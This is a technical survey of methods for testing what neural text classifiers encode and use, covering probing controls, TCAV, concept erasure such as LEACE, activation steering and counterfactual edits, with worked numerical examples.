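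Much of this information came from the input word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above chance, so a network can preserve a property without needing it or receiving it from pretrained vectors.

The same effect appeared in an artificial task where networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, and a classifier could detect it from the networks' vectors well above chance. The classifier did worse when the vectors were smaller, although the networks compared first letters about as accurately. This fits the difference between Ager's networks, where the mailing-list words stayed at the top in NNET-U but not in the more compressed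 NNET-B.

For NNET-U, the obvious comparison is with the input embedding. The input to NNET-B is less useful because one can identify almost perfectly from its word weights which films have "scary" in their reviews. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a control that gives the classifier short character sequences from the text instead of the hidden layer. That control makes sense for properties that people have judged, but it is less useful here because a label that records whether a word is present can be read directly from the text.

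An untrained copy of NNET-B is a better comparison, although a network can preserve a great deal of information about its input without any training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) predicted parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. A linear classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. It reached 96.3% on an untrained network that started from the same basic word vectors.

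Neither comparison rules out the class label as the explanation. Suppose "scary" has a kappa of 0.30 in the untrained copy and 0.55 in the trained network. Training has clearly made the word easier to read from the network, but predicting the word from the class label alone would give a kappa of 0.54.

### Separability within one class

If every film in the test is a horror film, a direction that only restates "horror" cannot separate those with "scary" in their reviews from those without it. The table compares the class-only layer with a second, invented layer. In the second layer, a classifier finds 80% of the films whose reviews contain the word and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and these rates are the same for horror and non-horror films.

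| | Class-only layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on all films | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Kappa within horror films | 0 | 0.72 |
| Kappa within other films | 0 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy where word and class disagree | 0% | 87% |

The last row covers horror films without the word and other films with it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) measure how much a classifier relies on a correlated property by comparing its accuracy on such exceptions with that of a classifier trained where the correlation is absent.

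It is best to fit the direction again within the class, not just score the original one there. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier can mix in class information even when the property alone would separate the documents perfectly. Take a space whose first coordinate measures fright and whose second measures resemblance to horror films, with four kinds of film:

- scary horror films at (1, 1)
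- horror films that are not scary at (−3, 1)
- other scary films at (3, −1)
- other films that are not scary at (−1, −1)

Fright alone separates the scary films from the rest, with the nearest films 1 unit from the boundary. But a support vector machine maximizes that distance, so it tilts the direction by 45 degrees towards horror, which puts all four kinds of film 1.41 units from the boundary. When fitted to horror films alone, it gives the direction of fright. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the class to indicate correctly whether the films nearest the boundary are scary, as it does here.

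When training continues after a network makes no more errors on its training examples, the last-layer vectors of each class bunch together almost at a point. Researchers call this neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that the remaining variation within a class can still be informative. They merged ten classes of images into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels until collapse occurred. They then looked for two clusters within each pair and trained a linear classifier on the clusters. It recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten.

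The experiment used images, and the merged classes looked very different from each other. Differences in how frightening horror films are may be subtler, so the hidden layers may not preserve them as well. With text too, a penalty on large weights can prevent a linear classifier from finding variation within a class if that variation is small, so the coordinates should be rescaled within the class before fitting.

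The within-class test leaves fewer films to compare, and these may still differ in their other genres. For example, a direction for "funny" could separate horror comedies from other horror films only because the layer stores the comedy label.

Conditional probing, a method that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose, can hold all the labels fixed at once. It compares a classifier that receives a baseline $B$ and the activation vector $h$ with one that receives the baseline alone:

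$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

Here Perf is any performance measure, the brackets concatenate two vectors, and the zeros replace the activation vector. If $B$ holds the 23 genre labels, the gain is how much the layer improves performance over the labels alone.

Hewitt and colleagues used a model's first layer as the baseline, not class labels. Subtracting the baseline's score suggested that later layers of the language model RoBERTa lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lose mainly what the first layer already provided. Subtraction lowers a layer's score for lacking information that the baseline has, even if the layer adds other information. The same could happen with class labels when a network misclassifies many films. However, a linear classifier that receives both inputs fits one direction for all classes, so it can miss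 a feature whose direction differs between horror films and comedies.

### The angle to the class's output weights

Horror films also differ in how strongly the network classifies them as horror. The final layer computes a score for each class,

$$s=u\cdot h+k$$

where $u$ holds the class's output weights and $k$ is a constant. If films with "scary" in their reviews get higher horror scores than other horror films, a direction can separate them within the class and still only repeat the network's score. The angle between the term direction $v$ and $u$ can reveal this. If the two are parallel, they rank every film in the same order.

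A wide angle between two directions does not guarantee different rankings. Suppose the films' first and second coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 25 and 1. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the scores they give the films have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is therefore worth calculating as well as the angle.

A term direction may also combine several classes. "Gore" might follow the score for horror plus part of the score for war films, minus part of the score for family films. To check, we can find the combination of all the output weights that lies closest to $v$. With 23 genres and 100 units, even a random direction has on average 23% of its squared length in the space that the output weights span, a cosine of about 0.48. The overlap suggests that a term direction combines classes only if its cosine is clearly higher than this.

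In the last hidden layer, a small angle between the "scary" direction and the output weights for horror has two possible explanations. The direction may only restate the label, or the network may recognise horror by how scary a film is. Either way, the direction should lie close to the horror weights, because this layer affects the answer only through the class scores. Moving a film's representation at right angles to all the output weights leaves those scores unchanged. A direction nearly at right angles to all the output weights clearly encodes something other than the label, but it has little effect on the scores.

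Frightening documentaries and gentle horror comedies are again a better test. Comparing a direction with the output weights is harder in earlier layers, because later layers can make its effect on the class scores vary from film to film.

### Control tasks with random labels

A high score can also come from the classifier's own ability to learn. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving every distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. A classifier can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo.

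| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural classifier is barely better than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorising random ones, which supports using linear classifiers for term directions. The linear classifier had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, although its accuracy on real tags was almost the same. Hewitt and Liang infer that the classifier relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network.

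Other researchers have questioned what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made the method look unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that a layer can encode which word it is processing, so success on the control task need not come from the classifier alone.

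Low selectivity can also reflect the choice of task. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), two measures of sentence structure had negative selectivity throughout the training of two language models. The random labels depended only on the word, whereas the real labels depended on the word's context and were harder to read.

Control tasks of this kind do not transfer well to whole documents. A classifier can memorise a word's tag in the training data and use it again in the test data because words recur, but each film occurs only once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a similar argument about an experiment in which no test word appears in the training data. When *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels among whole sequences, the control classifiers stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of chance on a task with two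 equally common answers. For documents, such a control mainly catches errors like test documents leaking into the training set.

Fully random labels cannot reveal that a direction only restates the class. Shuffling the "scary" labels among all films removes their connection with horror. The class-only layer then scores about 0 on the shuffled labels and 0.54 on the real ones, so it looks highly selective.

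*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its classifiers predict whether patching a given hidden state into a language model will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how easily the position can be read. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

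With films, the class takes the place of the position, so one can shuffle the "scary" labels among the horror films and, separately, among the other films, in both the training and the test data. The shares of 60% and 5% stay the same, so the class-only layer still scores about 0.54 and has no advantage on the real labels. The second layer in the earlier example would keep an advantage of about 0.14 if it also encodes the class. This control gives the class-only baseline without a formula and includes the effects of overfitting. If films have several genres, one should shuffle the labels only among films with the same combination of genres.

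*Excess Separability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in research on whether language models saw test questions during training. It requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. For term directions, the strongest classifier built from the class labels serves the same purpose as that surface-difference classifier.

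Directions calculated as a difference of means need a slightly different control, because no classifier is fitted to find them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with directions from randomised labels and with random directions. These two controls differ more in the spread of their scores than in their average scores, so the paper measures each result against the spread of the control it is compared with.

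### Label information in fine-tuned transformers

The risk of finding a restated label depends on the layer. Most transformer classifiers start as language models trained on large amounts of text. Researchers then fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect hate speech, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

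One study sorted the word vectors at each layer into 600 clusters and checked what the words in each cluster had in common. Before fine-tuning, BERT had clusters that matched parts of speech throughout the network. After training on sentiment, fewer than 5% of the clusters in the final layers matched parts of speech. Many upper-layer clusters instead contained words almost entirely from positive reviews or almost entirely from negative ones. In ALBERT, such clusters began to appear at the third layer. The hate speech task gave similar results, but the sentence-pair task did not, perhaps because its labels depend on how two sentences relate and not on particular words.

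We would expect this pattern if the label dominates the upper layers. Two unrelated words can share a cluster there because both come from positive reviews, and a direction fitted to either word would partly follow sentiment. The result may be somewhat exaggerated, since Durrani and colleagues clustered the same sentences they had used for fine-tuning, and a network usually separates its training examples more cleanly than new ones.

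Durrani and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which fine-tuning changed the upper layers but removed little of their linguistic information. The two findings may be compatible. Clustering shows the largest differences between vectors, while a linear classifier can also find small ones. Parts of speech could stop determining the clusters and still be recoverable from the vectors, as the original image classes were after collapse in Yang and colleagues' work.

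Later work mostly supports the idea that the labels mainly affect the upper layers. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) studied BERT with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. After fine-tuning, the last layer specialised in distinctions such as sentiment, but some task-related features appeared as early as the third layer. *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (2025) found that the classes became easier to separate mainly in the upper layers. The best layer was the tenth in one model and the eleventh in another trained more heavily on its original task.

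Training without class labels can also change the layers near the output. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer model this way to produce useful text vectors, and training only the last two layers worked almost as well as training all of them. So a large change in an upper layer is not enough to show that the layer has reorganised around the classes. Showing that would require calculating the class-only baseline and the within-class scores at each layer, before and after fine-tuning.

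## Testing whether the classifier uses a feature

A direction can encode more than the class label without influencing the classifier's answers. To test for influence, one has to change the activation vector or the text and see whether the class scores change. The smallest change is a tiny step along the direction, and the derivative of the class scores gives its effect without any new data.

### Sensitivity to a small step

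*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced concept vectors, also introduced a test called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Let $s(h)$ be the class score that the rest of the network computes from the activation vector $h$, before turning it into a probability. For a concept vector $v$, the sensitivity of a document is

$$S(h)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{s(h+\varepsilon v)-s(h)}{\varepsilon}=\nabla s(h)\cdot v$$

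where the gradient $\nabla s(h)$ lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate. If $S(h)$ is positive, a small step towards "scary" raises this film's horror score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's documents with positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 horror films have it, the score is 0.8.

Even a random set of examples gives a vector, so researchers refit the concept vector many times, typically 500, with new random counter-examples each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected of a meaningless vector. In one layer of an image network, this check removed a "dotted" vector that had seemed important for recognising zebras.

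The check is easy to pass. If each fit gives a score of either 0 or 1, and 56% of the 500 fits give 1, the average is about 2.7 standard errors above 0.5, which counts as significant. A poor choice of concept examples also affects all 500 fits in the same way, so the check does not detect it. For term directions, a stricter comparison uses vectors fitted after shuffling the word labels within each class.

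The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with a known answer. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in them, varying the share of wrong captions between networks. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where high accuracy meant that a network had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, the balance varied between networks, and the TCAV scores varied with it. However, it is much easier to separate a picture from its caption than to separate "scary" from "horror".

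### Why the last hidden layer gives only 0 or 1

When a layer feeds directly into the output, the class score is $s(h)=u\cdot h+k$, with the same output weights $u$ for every document. The gradient is therefore always $u$, and every film has the same sensitivity, $u\cdot v$. Either all horror films have positive sensitivity or none do, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0.

Both of the layers that Ager studied are of this kind. A "gore" direction with $u\cdot v=2$ and a "listinfo" direction with $u\cdot v=0.001$ would both get a TCAV score of 1 for horror. Replacing the class score with a probability doesn't help if the network computes each genre's probability separately, because the replacement only multiplies the sensitivity by a positive number. If the probabilities must add up to 1, the sign of the sensitivity can differ between films, since a step that raises the horror score may raise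 another genre's score more.

If $v$ is the difference of means, the sensitivity has an even simpler meaning:

$$u\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)=\bar s_1-\bar s_0$$

Here $\bar s_1$ is the average horror score of the films with the word, and $\bar s_0$ is the average score of those without it. If these are 0.5 and −1.2, the sensitivity is 1.7. One could calculate this number from the network's outputs alone. It is positive for any word whose films get higher horror scores on average, whatever the reason. TCAV at the last hidden layer can therefore reduce to the sign of the correlation between the word and the horror score.

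Earlier layers are more informative because the gradient varies. Suppose the score is $2\tanh(h_1)-\tanh(h_2)$ and the direction is (1, 1). At the point (0, 0), the sensitivity is 2 − 1 = 1. At (2, 0), the first tanh is almost flat, and the sensitivity is 0.14 − 1 = −0.86. In these layers, the share of positive values describes how the response varies between documents.

### Replacing hard votes with graded ones

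TCAV also ignores the size of the sensitivity, which makes its score unstable when the true sensitivity is near zero. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more data does not fix this. If a concept has no effect on a document's score, the estimated sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, so whether TCAV counts the document as positive remains random however large the sample.

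The usual remedy is to split the examples into batches, fit a vector to each and average the TCAV scores. This moves the result towards 0.5. Suppose the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when one vector is fitted to all the examples. The estimated sensitivity is then positive 98% of the time. With five batches, the standard error for each vector is $\sqrt5$ times as large, so each estimate is positive only 81% of the time.

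Schnoor and colleagues instead fit one vector to all the examples and replace the yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

The sum runs over the $m$ documents of the class. $S_i$ is a document's sensitivity, $\tau_i$ is its standard error over repeated samples of examples, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The setting $\kappa$ controls how close the votes are to 0 or 1. With $\kappa=1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for either sign. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same average as the method with $s$ batches and varies no more, under the paper's assumptions. For a sensitivity one standard error above zero, the old vote is 1, while the new vote is 0.84 with $\kappa=1$ and 0.69 with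 $\kappa=1/2$, the setting that matches five batches.

At the last hidden layer, all documents have the same $S_i$ and $\tau_i$. The new score is then one graded value instead of 0 or 1, but it still doesn't measure differences between documents. It also measures confidence in the sign of the effect rather than its strength. With enough examples, a tiny positive sensitivity gets a score close to 1, so $u\cdot v$ is worth reporting too.

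Tests on bird photographs covered ten attributes, ten classes and up to 400 examples per vector. The original score consistently varied the most, although the graded scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order. Schnoor and colleagues also compared the usual vector with one that averages differences within each species, as in fitting "scary" within each genre, and found that the two could differ considerably. For some graded methods, the error measured against the within-species vector rose slightly as the sample grew, because random error no longer obscured the difference between the two directions.

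### Abuse that a classifier misses

Researchers have used TCAV to predict which new kinds of text a classifier will handle badly. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained two classifiers for abusive posts, both built on the language model RoBERTa, on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. They then tested the classifiers on anti-Asian abuse that appeared during the pandemic. Most of the abuse was explicit in one set of test tweets and implicit in the other, such as insisting on calling the disease "wuhanvirus".

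They defined each concept with 100 tweets and made 1,000 vectors for it, each the average of five randomly chosen tweets. They then measured sensitivity on 2,000 other tweets. The table gives the average TCAV scores and, in the last two columns, the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Random tweets | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit anti-Asian abuse | AUC, mostly explicit | AUC, mostly implicit |
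|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| General tweets | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pandemic tweets, mostly implicit abuse | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The two older classifiers are sensitive only to explicit abuse, and both do worse on the mostly implicit tweets. But their AUC is lower by 0.10 for one and 0.04 for the other, far less than the gap between 0.9 and 0 suggests.

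The way Nejadgholi and colleagues built the vectors may explain this. Random tweets should score about 0.5, but here they score 0. The researchers had found that results with random counter-examples were too unstable to reproduce, so they used plain averages without subtracting anything. Each vector therefore includes whatever all tweets have in common. Suppose a step towards the average tweet lowers the abuse score by 2. If implicit abuse raises the score by 1 compared with the average tweet, the total is −1 and the TCAV score is 0. If explicit abuse raises it by 4, the total is 2 and the TCAV score is 1. A concept can therefore have a real but weaker influence and still get a TCAV score of 0. Subtracting the average of ordinary tweets from each vector would fix this.

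For general hate, the classifier trained on general tweets had an average score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.44, close to the 0.49 it would have had if every vector had scored exactly 0 or 1. Most vectors must therefore have scored near 0 or 1, as they would if the rest of the network were almost linear. So the average mainly reflects how many of the random groups of five tweets gave a positive result, not how many of the 2,000 test tweets did. Nejadgholi and colleagues also noticed that the choice of test tweets made little difference.

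A practical test gives stronger support. The researchers mixed each new tweet with explicit examples and recalculated the TCAV score, expecting it to fall if the tweet was not explicit. Adding the 3,000 pandemic tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia training data raised the AUC on the mostly implicit tweets from 0.64 to 0.81. Adding the 4,000 tweets about which the classifier was least confident raised it to only 0.69, and adding all 16,000 raised it to 0.72. The researchers used the test results to choose how many tweets to add, which makes both selection methods look somewhat better than they are, but the difference between them is large.

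A classifier can also rely too much on a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) addresses abuse classifiers that treat a topic as a cause of abuse because the topic was over-represented in the training data.

### Attributes that a speaking test encodes

A program that marks spoken English should not give lower marks because of a candidate's first language. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two such programs using 1,657 speakers. One uses transcripts with BERT, and the other uses sound and text with the speech model Whisper. For each attribute, the paper measures how accurately a linear classifier can detect it from a layer (guessing gives 50%), and the angle between the attribute's direction and the gradient of the predicted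 mark. The paper reports one minus the cosine of this angle; the table gives the cosine, so a positive value means that the attribute raises the mark.

| Attribute | Whisper, 2,048 numbers: accuracy | Cosine | BERT, 20 numbers: accuracy | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | 91.8% | 0.17 | 87.4% | 0.54 |
| Dutch as first language | 88.5% | 0.04 | 65.6% | 0.48 |
| Gujarati as first language | 88.9% | 0.00 | 66.4% | −0.10 |
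| Female | 85.0% | −0.02 | 51.8% | −0.11 |

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the Whisper layer encodes far more about the speakers than BERT does, but that these attributes barely affect the mark. A fairness check needs this distinction. However, they measured accuracy on the same speakers they used to fit the classifiers. With 2,048 numbers per speaker and only 1,657 speakers, a linear classifier can easily overfit, and their penalty on large weights limits this but does not prevent it. An overfitted direction would also tend to have a cosine near 0, so the pattern for Whisper could arise even if the layer encoded little about gender or first language. Accuracy on held-out speakers would show how much the layer encodes about these attributes.

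The cosines are also hard to compare, because the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.02 in the Whisper layer and 0.22 in the BERT layer. The cosine of −0.11 for women in BERT is well within the range expected by chance. The cosines for Dutch, 0.04 in Whisper and 0.48 in BERT, are each about twice the typical random size, so the two programs may differ less in this respect than they appear to from the raw values.

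Even if the Dutch direction has a real effect, that effect may not be unfair. Human examiners gave the Dutch speakers marks 0.82 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, so the direction probably represents good English in part. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who had the same human mark would remove much of this overlap.

### Removing a property

A gradient describes only tiny steps. Erasure is more drastic, because it removes everything a linear classifier can find about a property and then runs the rest of the network. To remove a single direction $v$, one subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along it:

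$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because the property may still be predictable from other directions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a new linear classifier and removes its directions until no linear classifier does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer.

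The researchers removed directions from the final vectors of BERT, which contain 768 numbers for each token, and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was about 94% in every row of the table.

| Property | Accuracy of reading it | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
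|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear classifier can identify where phrases start and end with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information does no harm. Removing part-of-speech information does much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions leaves almost nothing.

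Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the named property. They gave the true labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information too. Some of the recovery could come from the retraining itself, and retraining without the labels would show how much.

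The answer can also depend on whether the model can see the word it has to predict. In these tests it could, and removing phrase ends had no effect on accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Kumar and colleagues object that the classifier that finds the direction limits how well erasure works. They prove that if this classifier also uses features of the main task, the first projection damages those features, later projections cannot repair them, and enough projections can remove everything. In their experiments, the damage grew with the correlation between the property and the task, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Even a classifier that had never used the property either began to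 use it after erasure or became less accurate.

The four kinds of film from the previous section show how. The first coordinate measures fright and the second measures resemblance to horror films. Suppose the network's horror score is the second coordinate, so it does not depend on fright. Suppose also that scary horror films make up 40% of the collection, films that are neither scary nor horror make up another 40%, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. A support vector machine trained to detect scary films finds the direction (1, 1). The table shows the horror scores before and after three kinds of erasure; the last two are explained below.

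| Kind of film | Original score | Projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scary horror, at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Horror, not scary, at (−3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Scary, not horror, at (3, −1) | −1 | −2 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Neither, at (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

After the projection, 80% of the films lie exactly on the boundary between horror and other films, and the score depends on fright, which it did not before. A researcher who saw accuracy collapse would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on fright.

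Belrose and colleagues offer a more careful eraser in *LEACE* (2023). It makes the smallest average change to the vectors that leaves no linear classifier able to do better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this condition "linear guardedness". For a yes-or-no property, it means that the documents with and without the property have the same average vector, and the formula reduces to

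$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\quad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the documents. The filter $w$ measures how much of the property a document has, and the pattern $\delta$ is what the method subtracts. If the label of every document is known, as it is for the presence of a word, a version called Oracle LEACE can shift each group to the common average directly, which changes the vectors even less.

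In the example, LEACE keeps every film on the correct side of the boundary, so accuracy does not fall. It still changes the scores, even though the network ignores fright. Scary films are more often horror films, so their average horror score is higher than that of other films. LEACE makes the average vectors of the two groups equal, which makes their average scores equal too. At the last hidden layer, LEACE changes the scores whenever films with the property have a different average score from films without it, so a change in scores there is no evidence that the network uses the property.

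SPLINCE, a later method, addresses this objection by also preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. In the example, horror films keep their average score of 1, but the scores of individual films still change. But if the network did recognise horror partly by fright, SPLINCE would hide part of that effect, because it would still preserve the average difference in score between horror and other films.

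A better remedy is to fit the eraser to a balanced sample, with equal numbers of all four kinds of film. Being scary is then unrelated to being horror, and in this example LEACE leaves every horror score unchanged. Real collections may contain too few gentle horror films or frightening documentaries to build such a sample, although the question matters most for those films.

Erasure can also leave traces. LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can find. If half the scary films lie at −2 along some direction, the other half at 2, and all other films at 0, the averages are equal and LEACE changes nothing, yet a later layer could easily tell the groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear ranking can be informative when the averages are equal, because the groups can still differ in shape. It also considers a condition that applies within each class of the task. Training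 an eraser against an opponent does not guarantee better results. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one such method, RLACE, as training a linear classifier against a transformation that can remove only a limited number of directions. Kumar and colleagues studied a related approach that trains the main classifier together with the opponent, and found that on most datasets about as much of the property remained as in an ordinary classifier.

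### Moving activations along a direction

Researchers can also add a multiple of a direction to the activation vector, $h'=h+\alpha v$, and run the rest of the network. At the last hidden layer they learn nothing new from this, since each class score changes by $\alpha\,u\cdot v$. At earlier layers, the effect depends on the document and the step size.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction that is easy to read can be useless for changing the output. They studied language models, which give a probability to every token that might come next, and measured the total probability of tokens that express a concept. For a small step, the change in this total is approximately

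$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ lists how much the step changes each token's score, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 otherwise. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability $p$. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the output responds to the step. The second, responsiveness, is how much room the context leaves for the concept to become more or less likely. The third, alignment, is whether the step raises the scores of this concept's tokens relative to those of other tokens.

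The same formula works for a classifier, with categories in place of tokens. With two categories, the change in probability is $p(1-p)$ times the change in the difference between their scores. A film with a 50% probability of horror has $p(1-p)=0.25$, while a film with 99% has about 0.01. The same step therefore changes the first film's probability about 25 times as much, even if the network responds to fright equally in both, so it is better to report changes in scores as well as probabilities.

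Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models, using 16,000 passages. Low capacity reduced the effect of a step by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, adding the direction could make the concept less likely. The same direction could also work well at one token and badly at another. In a short text about coloured boxes, the "green" direction had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the last token. Moving the vector at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of moving the vector at the last token, although the last token had over three times the capacity.

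Only a small part of each space had much capacity. The median number of effective dimensions was between 23 and 47, about 1% of the total. When the researchers restricted linear classifiers to high-capacity directions, accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but a score for how well the directions changed the models' writing rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The ordinary classifiers evidently drew on many differences that the rest of the network hardly used. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than ordinary linear classifiers' directions, which supports using patterns rather than filters to change a representation.

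Large steps are a separate problem because they produce vectors unlike those of any real document. In a tanh layer, for example, a step can push a coordinate above 1, which no text could do. A sensible limit is the distance between the average vectors of documents with and without the property. Comparing the effect with that of equally long steps in random directions also shows whether the network responds to this direction in particular or to any change of that size.

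### Editing the text

All these tests depend on a direction that someone has fitted, and the direction may have the wrong name. Editing the text avoids this problem. One takes a review, rewrites it so that the film sounds frightening but is otherwise the same, and compares the horror scores. The average over $n$ pairs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s(\text{edited}_i)-s(\text{original}_i)\bigr)$$

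estimates the effect of fright on the whole classifier. *CEBaB* (2022), which sets out to estimate the causal effects of real-world concepts on the behaviour of language models, drew on crowdworkers for its texts.

It is hard to change only one property of a text. Replacing "unsettling" with "soothing" may also make a review sound less like a horror review, and the test is meant to separate fright from genre. Kumar and colleagues note that for most sensitive or misleading concepts, nobody knows the correct change to the text. People who have not seen the classifier's scores can at least rate each original and edited review for fright, genre and overall opinion, and discard pairs that differ in more than fright. Paraphrases that change as many words but keep the same level of fright show how much the score varies for other reasons.

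Length is another obstacle. Ager's film documents combine all the reviews of a film, so changing one review would have little effect and rewriting them all would take a lot of work. Newsgroup posts are easier to rewrite. Language models can also write texts in bulk. Shafran and Geva used one to continue the same 304 openings with and without each concept.

An edit shows that the classifier responds to a property, but not that a particular direction carries the response. To connect the two, one can record the activation vectors of both versions, $h$ and $h_e$, and change the original only along the direction:

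$$h'=h+\frac{v\cdot(h_e-h)}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Suppose the full edit raises the horror score by 2.0 and this partial change raises it by 1.5. If the network after this layer is roughly linear, about three-quarters of the increase comes through the "scary" direction. If the partial change has no effect, the network detects fright in some other way, even if the direction ranks the films well.

### What each result supports

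The tests answer different questions, and each positive result has at least one rival explanation.

| Result | What one can say | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is consistently positive | Small steps along the direction raise the class score | The direction includes another property that raises the score |
| Erasure changes the output more than random removal does | The output depends on something the eraser removed | The eraser also removed a correlated property |
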